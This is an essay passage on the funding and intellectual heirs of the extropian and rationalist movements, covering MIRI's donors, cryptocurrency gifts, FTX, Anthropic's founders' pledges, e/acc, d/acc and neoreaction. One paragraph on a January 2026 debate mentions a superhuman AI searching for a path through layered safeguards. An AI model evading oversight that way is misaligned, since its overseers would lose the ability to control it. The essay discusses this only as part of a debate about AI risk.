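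The extropians also discussed subjects that other people avoided, including drugs and polyamory. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 20% of respondents preferred polyamory, but only 15 of 270 had more than one partner. Both groups were strongest in a region with a long history of sexual experimentation, so the rationalists may not have picked up this preference from the extropians.

Political taboos caused more trouble. An extropian student group at MIT angered many people there with a mailing against affirmative action, and Bostrom wrote a racist message to the extropians' list in 1996 for which he later apologised. In his 2002 reply to Finney, Dai sympathised with a subscriber who had faced emotional reactions after rejecting a popular philosophical position. LessWrong's readers were still willing to follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion, but Yudkowsky warned them that party politics makes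 people reason badly. The reader who defended libertarian research in 2009 felt obliged to mention this warning first and said he was reluctant to discuss the subject at length.

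## Who paid: funding from the 1990s to 2026

Max More recalled on Roots of Progress that the Extropy Institute started with no money and that Silicon Valley's millions went to the organisations that came after it. If he is right, any money the extropians passed on to their successors must have come from individual members. The Singularity Institute is the best place to check this, because Yudkowsky came to it from the extropians' mailing list, its tax returns are public, and it names most of its larger donors. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

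### The first donors

Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the institute, has the clearest roots in the 1990s groups of any of its backers, since he wrote to the extropians' list. It is uncertain how much he and Sabine Atkins, the third founder, gave. *SIAI an examination*, a 2011 analysis of the institute's tax returns by a member of Alcor, reports that Yudkowsky was paid through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and that, according to the returns, no "public funds" went into them. If "public funds" meant donations from the public, somebody close to the institute was paying its main researcher, and the Atkinses are the most likely candidates.

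The institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. Yudkowsky released the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* ten days later, so public donations cannot have paid for the idea that defined the institute.

The first rich outsider was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Over the winter of 2005–06 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisors. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. *SIAI an examination* expresses surprise at how heavily the institute relied on a few large donors instead of the many small ones expected. The sums were still small. In 2009 a contractor stole $118,803, almost as much as Thiel's 2007 donation.

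Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, and Edwin Evans, a company founder, matched donations to the institute up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. In a comment on the 2011 analysis, Yudkowsky complained that humanity was allocating less than a million dollars a year to the institute. He was right. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists its 2011 revenue as $946,356.

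### Who gave what

The amounts for MIRI below come mostly from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists lifetime totals up to April 2026. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes where many of the largest donors got their money.

| Donor | Source of the fortune | Recipient | Amount | When | Tie to the 1990s groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Uncertain | Singularity Institute | Uncertain | From 2000 | Brian wrote to the extropians' list |
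| Peter Thiel | PayPal, venture capital | MIRI | $1.6 million | From 2005 | None known |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, Kazaa | MIRI | $1.6 million | From 2010 | None known |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | 2015 | None known |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Facebook | MIRI | $15.9 million | From 2016 | None known |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Facebook | MIRI | $10 million | 2026 | None known |
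| Jed McCaleb | Ripple, Stellar (cryptocurrencies) | MIRI | $0.8 million | By 2026 | None known |
| Anonymous investors | Ethereum (cryptocurrency) | MIRI | $19.5 million | 2017, 2021, 2026 | Unknown |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | MIRI | $5.4 million | From 2017 | None; born in 1994 |
| Vitalik Buterin | SHIB tokens that strangers sent him | Future of Life Institute | About $500 million | 2021 | None |
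| Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX | Cryptocurrency trading | MIRI | $0.1 million | By 2022 | None known |
| FTX Future Fund | FTX | Many organisations | About $160 million promised | 2022 | None known |

Open Philanthropy's total of $15.9 million does not include Moskovitz's $10 million, although he supplies much of its money. Its grants to MIRI in 2016, 2017 and 2020 account for about $12 million of that total, and the remaining $4 million or so is too little to include his $10 million.

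About 16 sources have each given MIRI at least $500,000, counting the anonymous gifts of 2017, 2021 and 2026 separately. Together they have given about $62.6 million. MIRI's tax returns show $61.6 million in contributions from all donors between 2010 and 2024, and it has since announced another $16.3 million. These large donors therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the total.

| Kind of donor | Who this includes | Total | Share |
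|---|---|---|---|
| Known members of the 1990s groups | Nobody | $0 | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency fortunes | Anonymous Ethereum investors, Buterin, McCaleb | $25.7 million | 41% |
| Other donors who arrived after 2000 | Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Thiel and four others | $31.7 million | 51% |
| Organisations that pass on other people's money | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Long-Term Future Fund | $5.3 million | 8% |

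The figure of zero is slightly too low because it leaves out the Atkinses and some smaller donors with links to the older movements. Martine Rothblatt, a transhumanist entrepreneur, gave $25,000, and Peter McCluskey, one of the first contributors to Overcoming Bias, gave $34,100. Counting these two as heirs of the 1990s movements would add less than 0.1 per cent. A million dollars from the Atkinses would add less than two per cent.

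The anonymous donors are a larger source of uncertainty. They gave 31% of the large gifts, and they could include a former cypherpunk who bought Ethereum early.

The result also depends on which recipients are counted. Adding Musk's and Buterin's gifts to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, would raise cryptocurrency's share to 92%. Adding all of Coefficient Giving's grants would reverse this, since it has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But the extropians and cypherpunks are not major funders under any choice of recipients. More was right that his institute's successors received millions, but very little of the money can be traced to people from his movement.

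### Cryptocurrency and the gifts of 2021

MIRI received 42% of its 2010 to 2024 contributions in 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced the two gifts responsible. An anonymous investor gave 3,001 units of MKR, a token that gives its holders votes in a project on the Ethereum network, and MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, unexpectedly gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement.

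MIRI has given conflicting accounts of who donated $1.01 million in 2017. In 2021 it wrote that the anonymous donor had made that gift. Its current list of large donors attributes the gift to someone else and shows the anonymous donor giving in 2018 and 2021. The shares above are the same either way, because both accounts describe Ethereum investors.

Buterin's larger gifts that year came from new "meme" tokens such as SHIB. Their creators had sent him huge quantities, apparently hoping his name would attract buyers. *How Effective Altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* puts the tokens' value at about $13 billion at the peak and describes how effective altruists encouraged him to sell them and give the proceeds away. People connected with LessWrong also tried to reach him, though one of them was unsure how much difference this made.

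The headline figures for these gifts are unreliable because selling so much of a cryptocurrency pushes its price down. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) reports that Buterin expected the Future of Life Institute to be able to sell only a small part of its SHIB, but the institute raised roughly $500 million. By 2024 it was spending $17.4 million a year and had only $6.35 million in assets, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, so it had spent most of the money or passed it to other organisations.

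Buterin gave far more to the extropians' central cause than to MIRI. *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* values his gift to the anti-ageing Methuselah Foundation at $330 million, about 75 times his gift to MIRI that year. The true ratio was smaller, because most of the Methuselah gift was in new tokens whose price fell as the news spread. He gave another $1 billion in such tokens to Covid relief in India, a cause unconnected to the extropians or cypherpunks.

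These fortunes depend on technology that the cypherpunks helped to make possible. Ethereum followed Bitcoin, and Bitcoin's proof of work came from Adam Back's hashcash. Without the cypherpunks, MIRI might not have received two-fifths of its large gifts. But thousands of people with no interest in AI safety made money from the same technology. The cypherpunks did not choose who received the gifts, and nothing in their programme favoured research on superhuman AI.

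The timing of the gifts also depended on the market. MIRI explains in a footnote to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that cryptocurrency donors have mostly given during boom years, and that falling prices in late 2025 may have reduced their support. That fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026, $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor more than made up the difference. The anonymous donor was almost certainly the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists for that year.

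### How GiveWell's founders came round

MIRI's largest named funder was sceptical at first. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, kept receiving questions about the Singularity Institute from its followers. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) acknowledges that its writer knew about the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and the institute's president, Michael Vassar. The blogs had caught the attention of people who would later direct billions of dollars, but had not yet won their support.

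Open Philanthropy (2011) records a conversation from the following February in which GiveWell accepted that an unfriendly superhuman AI could end humanity but doubted that the institute's work would help prevent it. GiveWell observed that impressive people spoke at the institute's conferences, but "few explicitly endorse your mission and capability to follow through on it". In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong.

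Karnofsky later helped set up Open Philanthropy, which spends the money of Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research", as it wrote at the time. It gave a further $3.75 million in 2017 and about $7.7 million in 2020. Karnofsky had begun as an outsider who read the blogs and disagreed with much of them. His case supports the idea that the rationalists' writing helped bring them money, though this happened through argument and took six years.

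*Timeline of the rationality community* reports that MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the organization, and four named the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

Even so, MIRI remained a minor recipient. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted $583.5 million in gifts from nine rich donors to AI nonprofits since 2015. MIRI received $15.2 million from all its donors from 2015 to 2018, equal to 2.6% of that amount. Much of the nine donors' money went to building AI rather than making it safe, including $125 million that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave to his own research institute.

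### Which money changed the agenda

A donor shapes an organisation's agenda if the organisation changes what it does to get or keep the donor's money. Most of MIRI's large donors did not shape its agenda, because they arrived after Yudkowsky had settled on the problem it would work on. MIRI was five years old when Thiel began funding it and sixteen when Open Philanthropy did.

The Atkinses are the most likely exception. If they funded Yudkowsky's early grants, they gave him several years to work on Friendly AI before anyone with a large fortune was interested. The extropians' contribution would then be far more important than one would expect from its share of the funding. This is an inference, and Yudkowsky was already writing about AI before the institute existed.

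Donors did gain formal power through seats on the institute's board. A comment on *SIAI an examination* describes a five-member board in 2011, made up of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors. The institute's tax returns list Edwin Evans, who has given $639,196, as chair from 2014 to 2022. Yudkowsky has chaired the board since 2023. With a majority on the board, donors could have changed the institute's direction, but Yudkowsky's research continued, so they seem to have joined because they agreed with him.

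Criticism from Karnofsky, a possible donor, may have had more effect than an actual gift. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits his critique with making the institute reconsider its research priorities and how it communicated with donors. Within a year it had given up its conferences and turned to mathematical research. But its new director, Luke Muehlhauser, had already wanted the institute to do more research when the critique appeared, so Karnofsky may have strengthened a decision already under way.

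It is harder to tell whether funding changed the direction of the Center for Applied Rationality. Open Philanthropy gave it $304,000 for a summer programme in May 2016 and $1,035,000 for general use in July. That December the centre announced its focus on AI safety, one of its new funder's main concerns. The grants may have influenced this decision, but the centre had been trying to justify itself as an effective altruist project since at least 2015, so the hope of winning such grants could have influenced it before it received one.

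The 2021 cryptocurrency gifts had almost the opposite effect, since they freed MIRI from having to please anyone. The anonymous donor's only published condition was that MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. From 2022 to 2024 MIRI received $3.4 million in contributions, less than a fifth of the $18.7 million it spent. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. In those years it moved from technical research towards arguing for limits on AI development, without first having to convince new donors.

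### From the Summits to DeepMind and Anthropic

The institute's conferences brought its donors together with people who were starting companies. It launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The event was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsorship. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, and by 2010 the event was making a profit. In December 2012 the institute announced the sale of the Summit to Singularity University, a training company.

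The August 2010 Summit in San Francisco had the most important consequences. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind in London, both spoke there. Hassabis later said he used the trip to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Tallinn and Musk also invested before Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Summit gave the founders access to a donor who already took superhuman AI seriously, when few investors did, though they might have found other backers without it. Thiel was investing in a business, so the money is poor evidence that DeepMind adopted the institute's views.

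The same donors backed less successful ventures. When Vassar left the institute in 2012 to start MetaMed, which sold medical research to wealthy patients, Thiel put in $500,000 and Tallinn also took part.

The links to Anthropic also go back to May and June 2011, when Karnofsky and Tallinn corresponded about whether the Singularity Institute deserved support. Dario Amodei joined their first telephone call. Ten years later Amodei was running Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large investment round. Anthropic (2021) announced that the round had raised $124 million and named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the other investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of MIRI's largest donors, had helped to finance a company that builds the kind of technology MIRI warns about.

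This early money came from people worried about AI, before Anthropic had a product to sell. Later investors also had ordinary commercial reasons. When the company went public in November 2026, Amazon's and Google's stakes were together worth about $316 billion, more than twice the seven founders' $142 billion, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share sale raised about $93.5 billion, roughly 750 times as much as the round Tallinn led.

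### What the FTX collapse changed

For most of 2022, a single cryptocurrency fortune seemed like it might pay for much of AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second investment round that spring. Anthropic also listed his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as well as Tallinn, among the investors. Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February and had promised about $160 million by the autumn.

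FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. Some organisations that had already received money later had to return it. The bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay FTX's creditors, so the large gain that followed went to other investors instead of charity. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

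MIRI lost little directly from the FTX scandal. Alameda Research had given it $132,226 in all, about 0.2% of the total MIRI received in large gifts. Factors other than the scandal could explain why MIRI's contributions fell by 94% between 2021 and 2022. Two gifts had made 2021 exceptional, cryptocurrency prices had been falling for months before November 2022, and MIRI was not holding fundraisers.

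The damage to effective altruism was greater, because Bankman-Fried was one of its best-known supporters and a major donor. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They have had trouble acting on this. Losing FTX left the movement more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, and Moskovitz's gift to MIRI in early 2026 was almost three times what MIRI raised in its whole 2025 fundraiser.

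### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

The next fortune, from Anthropic, may be much larger. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, recalls sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes "could do the most good". If his memory is accurate, their interest in giving is older than the company. Effective altruists ask a similar question, but the two students could have reached it without hearing of the movement.

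All seven Anthropic founders have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the founders' 1.69 billion shares and the latest private price, about $59 a share. At the offering price of $83 a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. That is 14 times what Coefficient Giving has distributed since 2014 and about 1,800 times the total of MIRI's large gifts.

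None of this money has been received yet. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates or recipients (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares. They can give the shares away without losing control, since a founder who keeps 2% of the original holding still has a say in how the founders cast their joint 50.1% of the vote.

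Two other sources may pay out sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Many of them can sell or give away most of their stock from next spring. The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but it has not announced when the fund will start giving.

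Anthropic's own commitments have so far gone mainly to causes outside effective altruism, although some observers expect charities connected to the movement to gain the most. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another $40 million, or 9% of the $440 million total, went to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That money paid for political advocacy rather than the research that the Atkinses, Thiel and Tallinn had supported.

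## Techno-optimism and accelerationism

Max More never shared the fear of AI that some of this money now supports. While Yudkowsky was growing alarmed, More was working on a general rule for when to restrict a technology, and it favoured going ahead. Several later movements are as optimistic as he was, and some of their supporters have far more money and political influence than the extropians had.

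### The proactionary principle

More wrote the proactionary principle after the Extropy Institute's 2004 Vital Progress Summit, whose speakers included Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. More and the speakers were responding to the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. Under a well-known version from 1999, people should take precautions against a possible harm even before scientists have established its cause, and whoever proposes an activity must show that it is safe.

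More's *The Proactionary Principle* shifted the burden of proof to those who want restrictions. He asked them to count the benefits lost by abandoning a technology and to treat natural and man-made risks alike. In his view, they should restrict an activity only if its possible harm was both probable and severe, and only in proportion to that harm. He argued that always following the precautionary principle would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

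The argument works well for all three of those technologies because people could learn from accidents with them. The principle's implications for superhuman AI are less clear. More prioritized known threats over hypothetical ones and immediate threats over distant ones, which counts against restricting AI. But he also prioritized irreversible harms and risks to human life, and human extinction is the extreme case of both. The answer therefore depends on how probable the catastrophe is, which the principle cannot determine.

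Another difficulty, which Holbrook and Briggle (2013) raised in *Knowing and acting*, is that how much people want to know before acting tends to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. In their example of fossil fuels, a company that profits from production without bearing the full cost of pollution will prefer to act first and fix problems later, while neighbours worried about their water will prefer to wait.

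The principle also shows that More's idea of rationality had changed since 1998, when he mentioned cognitive biases without proposing any way to correct them. The first version told decision-makers to allow for "common reasoning biases". The second, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), recommended disinterested experts, review panels and a devil's advocate. More (2005) sent a nearly final text to the extropians' list that November, so extropians were discussing procedures against bias a year before the blog Overcoming Bias began. The error More described most specifically was exaggerating the dangers of technology, and he gave less attention to excessive optimism.

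### Effective accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" comes from a different tradition. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land and others at Warwick University in England wrote about capitalism and technology as a single process that would outgrow human beings. They wanted to speed it up. Ecstatic Integration, a newsletter critical of Land, calls this a nihilist version of Californian extropianism, but the resemblance is not evidence that Land got the idea from California.

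Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its introduction to May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos invited people to join. Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who named his chip company Extropic. He and another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, set out the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

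Verdon and Bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, in which matter supplied with energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more energy. They treat evolution as a special case, since living things that capture more energy can make more copies of themselves, and intelligence helps them find that energy. They see companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of these organisms. They conclude that people should help this process and that governments should not try to steer it.

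Their case against regulation also relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other stands still. Their combined size grows by 5% in the first year and about 5.2% in the second, because the faster company now makes up more of the total. If both had grown by 5% a year, the combined rate would have stayed at 5%. Regulators who make everyone behave alike therefore risk losing the gains from selection.

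This is close to More's use of Hayek, and it has the same weakness when a failed experiment harms people who never agreed to it. Selection among many companies works only if the others survive the worst failure. Fisher's theorem also doesn't establish whether what grows fastest is good for anybody.

The step from physics to ethics is weaker still. Verdon and Bayeslord want to follow the "will of the universe", meaning its tendency towards greater civilisations that use more energy. But a forest fire disperses energy much faster than a living forest, and few people would prefer the fire. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her body to nourish younger organisms. Verdon and Bayeslord also assert that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones, so nobody need worry about a future full of intelligence that feels nothing.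 They give no evidence for this important claim.

They contrast e/acc with transhumanism, which they consider too attached to the human form. The contrast does not fit the extropians, whose magazine covered mind uploading and whose leader saw humanity as a passing stage. In October 2024 More wrote an essay on e/acc, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted his summary of it. He found "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism", pointed out errors in the contrast and criticised the appeal to the universe's will, but concluded that e/acc was more right than wrong. A former participant in the extropians' discussions went further, writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is "really about all the things we used to discuss".

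More has an interest in claiming successors, and the *Notes* credit Land, never the extropians. The company's name is better evidence of a link to the extropians. "Extropic" is an unusual word and they did most to spread it, so Verdon probably knew of them. But he had built a philosophy on entropy and had an obvious reason to want a word for its opposite, and the name does not show which ideas he took.

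### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later a large venture capital firm, gave accelerationism a much bigger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He held that free markets direct technology best, cited Hayek against central planning, and took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land.

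Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and called deaths that an AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". This keeps More's reasoning about lost benefits but leaves out his view that decision-makers should also estimate the harm a technology might do. By Andreessen's standard, someone who delays a medicine to test it is a murderer if the medicine works, but the standard doesn't count the people whom testing saves from a bad medicine.

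He also wanted to raise everyone's energy use to the American level and then increase it a thousandfold, and thought this need not harm the environment because nuclear power produces no carbon emissions. An American uses energy at a rate of roughly 10 kilowatts. If 8 billion people each used a thousand times as much, they would use nearly half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun. Almost all of that energy would end up as heat, whatever its source, and would warm the planet by tens of degrees, so growth on that scale would have to happen mostly in space.

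Andreessen denied being a utopian, but Meyer (2023) rejected the denial in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto ends with a list of enemies, which includes existential risk, technology ethics and the precautionary principle, and a list of 56 "patron saints". The saints include Hayek, Kurzweil and Land, as well as Verdon and Bayeslord under their pseudonyms, but not Max More.

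Andreessen cites Kurzweil's law that technological advances speed up further advances, and Kurzweil spoke at the Extropy Institute's summit. But Kurzweil also explained the law in bestsellers that anyone in the technology industry might have read. As with Vinge in the 1990s, shared reading is enough to explain the similarity, so the citation doesn't establish a link to the Extropians.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

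Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder whose donations supported both AI safety and anti-ageing research, answered Andreessen within six weeks with "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word essay. Buterin agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm but thought superhuman AI was unusually dangerous. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

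Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. Encryption is a good example, because scrambling a message takes an instant, while reading it without the key may take an impossible amount of computing. Vaccines and clean indoor air protect people from both engineered and natural diseases. Buterin objected to both sides of the AI debate because, as Unchained quotes him, too many of their plans give a small group "extreme and opaque power", a worry closer to the cypherpunks' than to Yudkowsky's.

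Defence does not always have the advantage, however. Someone spreading a disease has to succeed only once, whereas a health service must protect millions of people. If the same is true of advanced AI, giving it to everybody would make the world more dangerous. Buterin allowed for this in a follow-up essay a year later. According to Coinlive, he proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and a "soft pause" built into hardware that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. He was willing to accept a control that Andreessen and Verdon would reject, though whoever operated it would hold some of the concentrated power he feared.

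Rationalists received d/acc more warmly than the other two movements. habryka (2023), who runs LessWrong, reposted the essay there and agreed with much of it despite "conflicting feelings". The best-documented tie to the extropians is Robin Hanson, who joined Buterin on the *d/acc closing panel* at an Ethereum conference in November 2024. Buterin had already been promoting d/acc for a year, so the panel is evidence of friendly contact but not of where the idea came from.

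The table compares the four positions with the extropian principles of 1995.

| Extropian principle | Proactionary principle | e/acc | Andreessen | d/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Protects research on ageing and disease | Intelligence spreads beyond the solar system | 50 billion people or more, some on other planets | Longer lives, with less stress on expansion |
| Self-Transformation | Not covered | Minds leave biology behind | New skills, and machines that assist people | Brain technology, perhaps merging with AI |
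| Dynamic Optimism | Hope, with harms counted | "Faith" in the process | More technology can solve any material problem | Hope, if people choose technologies carefully |
| Intelligent Technology | Allowed unless critics make a case against it | A way to capture more energy | The only lasting source of growth | Defensive technology first |
| Spontaneous Order | Freedom to experiment, within a formal procedure | Markets as a form of intelligence | Markets, citing Hayek | Decentralisation and democratic decisions |
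| Relation to the extropians | Written by their leader | Resemblance, a suggestive company name, no credit | Shared sources, no credit | Resemblance and a tie through Hanson |

Extropianism and e/acc differ most over optimism. In 1995 More asked for positive expectations without blind faith, while Verdon and Bayeslord explicitly ask for "faith". Buterin's conditional hope is closer to More's wording, although More himself sympathizes more with e/acc.

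### The debate of 9 January 2026

Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all veterans of the extropians' list, discussed AI online in January 2026. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project organised the event and was not neutral, having accused Yudkowsky in its announcement of treating speculation as prediction. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer belongs to the "hardline pro-AI camp", called the event an extropian revival. The fullest summary is Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), which is unsigned but agrees with Mindplex on the main points.

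More argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that superhuman AI might prevent it, so a ban would also cause deaths. If ageing kills 40 million people a year and AI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to 400 million deaths, or 5% of the 8 billion people now alive. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. The threshold is lower if other research would defeat ageing anyway, or if future generations count. Yudkowsky considers extinction nearly certain if anyone builds such an AI with current methods, so he can accept More's concern about ageing and still want a ban.

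They also disagreed about whether imperfect safeguards could be enough. Sandberg defended the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of protection has holes but few dangers pass through all of them. Five independent layers that each stop 90% of failures would let through one in 100,000. This assumes the holes are in unrelated places, but an AI smarter than its guards could look for a path through all of them. Yudkowsky compared reading such a system's thoughts to playing against an alien whose mind you can read but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, but thought the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

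More doubted that many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that a mind with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people much as a mind with one such goal would. His warning covered any superhuman AI whose inner workings its makers cannot inspect, not only today's language models. More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, partly because they had not yet done anything truly novel. That reason no longer holds, because AI systems have since proved important new theorems.

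The sharpest disagreement was about the use of force. Vita-More asked what Yudkowsky would do about a country that ignored a ban. Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb a forbidden data centre with conventional weapons if North Korea built one. He would consider this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. More feared that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. Sandberg took treaties more seriously, but noted that AI was becoming more efficient and so harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which require large enrichment plants.

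Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes another debate with Yudkowsky, in which Mark Miller, one of the "high-tech Hayekians" of the 1980s, made a related objection. Miller argued that a pause would make a single AI more likely to dominate the world, which he considered the greatest danger. A secret government project might continue while open competitors stopped. The objection is strong if nobody can verify the pause, but much weaker if inspectors can find hidden computers.

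Yudkowsky said that the four had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". His one source of hope supports this, since it is a very extropian idea. He would rather enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading a hundred very cautious people who could modify one of their number, observe the result and proceed slowly. He rejected the extropians' expectation that AI would turn out well but kept much of their picture of a good future. Critics make a similar observation about the wider quarrel. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* puts the accelerationists and effective altruists an inch apart on a five-foot map.

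### Neoreaction

Neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with rule by a monarch or a chief executive. The movement's founder, the programmer Curtis Yarvin, began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. The movement's relationship to the rationalists is hard to classify because its members were in contact with them, but most rationalists rejected its conclusions.

Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias in its early years and debated futarchy with Hanson in January 2010. Michael Anissimov, the SL4 veteran who had shared a house with Gordon Worley, was the Singularity Institute's media director and later helped run More Right, a neoreactionary blog whose name played on LessWrong. Evans calls the far-right group that LessWrong attracted "tiny but thriving" in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 6*.

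The survey evidence supports describing the neoreactionary group as "tiny". In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 28 respondents, or 0.9%, called themselves neoreactionary. Some people may have hidden their views, and others had probably left for their own blogs, but even five times as many would have been under 5%. A survey cannot measure how much attention the group received, however, and a few persistent commenters can make up a large part of a discussion.

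After a 2013 news article connected the rationalists with neoreaction, Yudkowsky said that More Right was not an acknowledged offshoot of LessWrong and that his community was explicitly "pro-Enlightenment". Scott Alexander first published a sympathetic summary of reactionary ideas and then, in October 2013, a very long rebuttal, which argued among other things that past monarchies had been far less stable than neoreactionaries claimed. His serious treatment of these ideas gave readers reasons to reject them, but also introduced many readers to them.

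Yarvin could not have got his doctrine from LessWrong, which launched two years after he began writing. The rationalists did give his movement an audience and at least one prominent recruit. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas calls Peter Thiel Yarvin's benefactor, and Thiel also funded the Singularity Institute. This is weak evidence of influence, since two groups can share a donor without influencing each other.

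Thomas, a critic of transhumanism, counts Thiel and Patri Friedman, a former board member of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, among the developers of neoreaction, and links the movement to e/acc and Andreessen. The connections are real, since Land embraced Yarvin's politics, Andreessen honours Land, and the e/acc *Notes* praise a scheme for many small states competing for members. But Yarvin is not a techno-optimist. In Gray Mirror's *A techno-pessimist manifesto*, he mocked Andreessen's text as "hopium" and recommended a visit to Johannesburg as a cure for optimism. Competition between states resembles the extropians' spontaneous order, but Yarvin wants each state to have the central authority that More's principles opposed.

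### The optimists and the government in late 2026

Several technology investors sympathetic to e/acc supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and Thomas describes how ties between such figures and the government grew in 2025. Accelerationists had chosen effective altruists as their opponents, and officials attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. That November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

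The accelerationists still do not have the freedom they wanted. The same administration agreed voluntary safety commitments with the largest AI companies, and Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. Andreessen's firm helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws. The newsletter Transformer reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms, while groups favouring safety rules did well.

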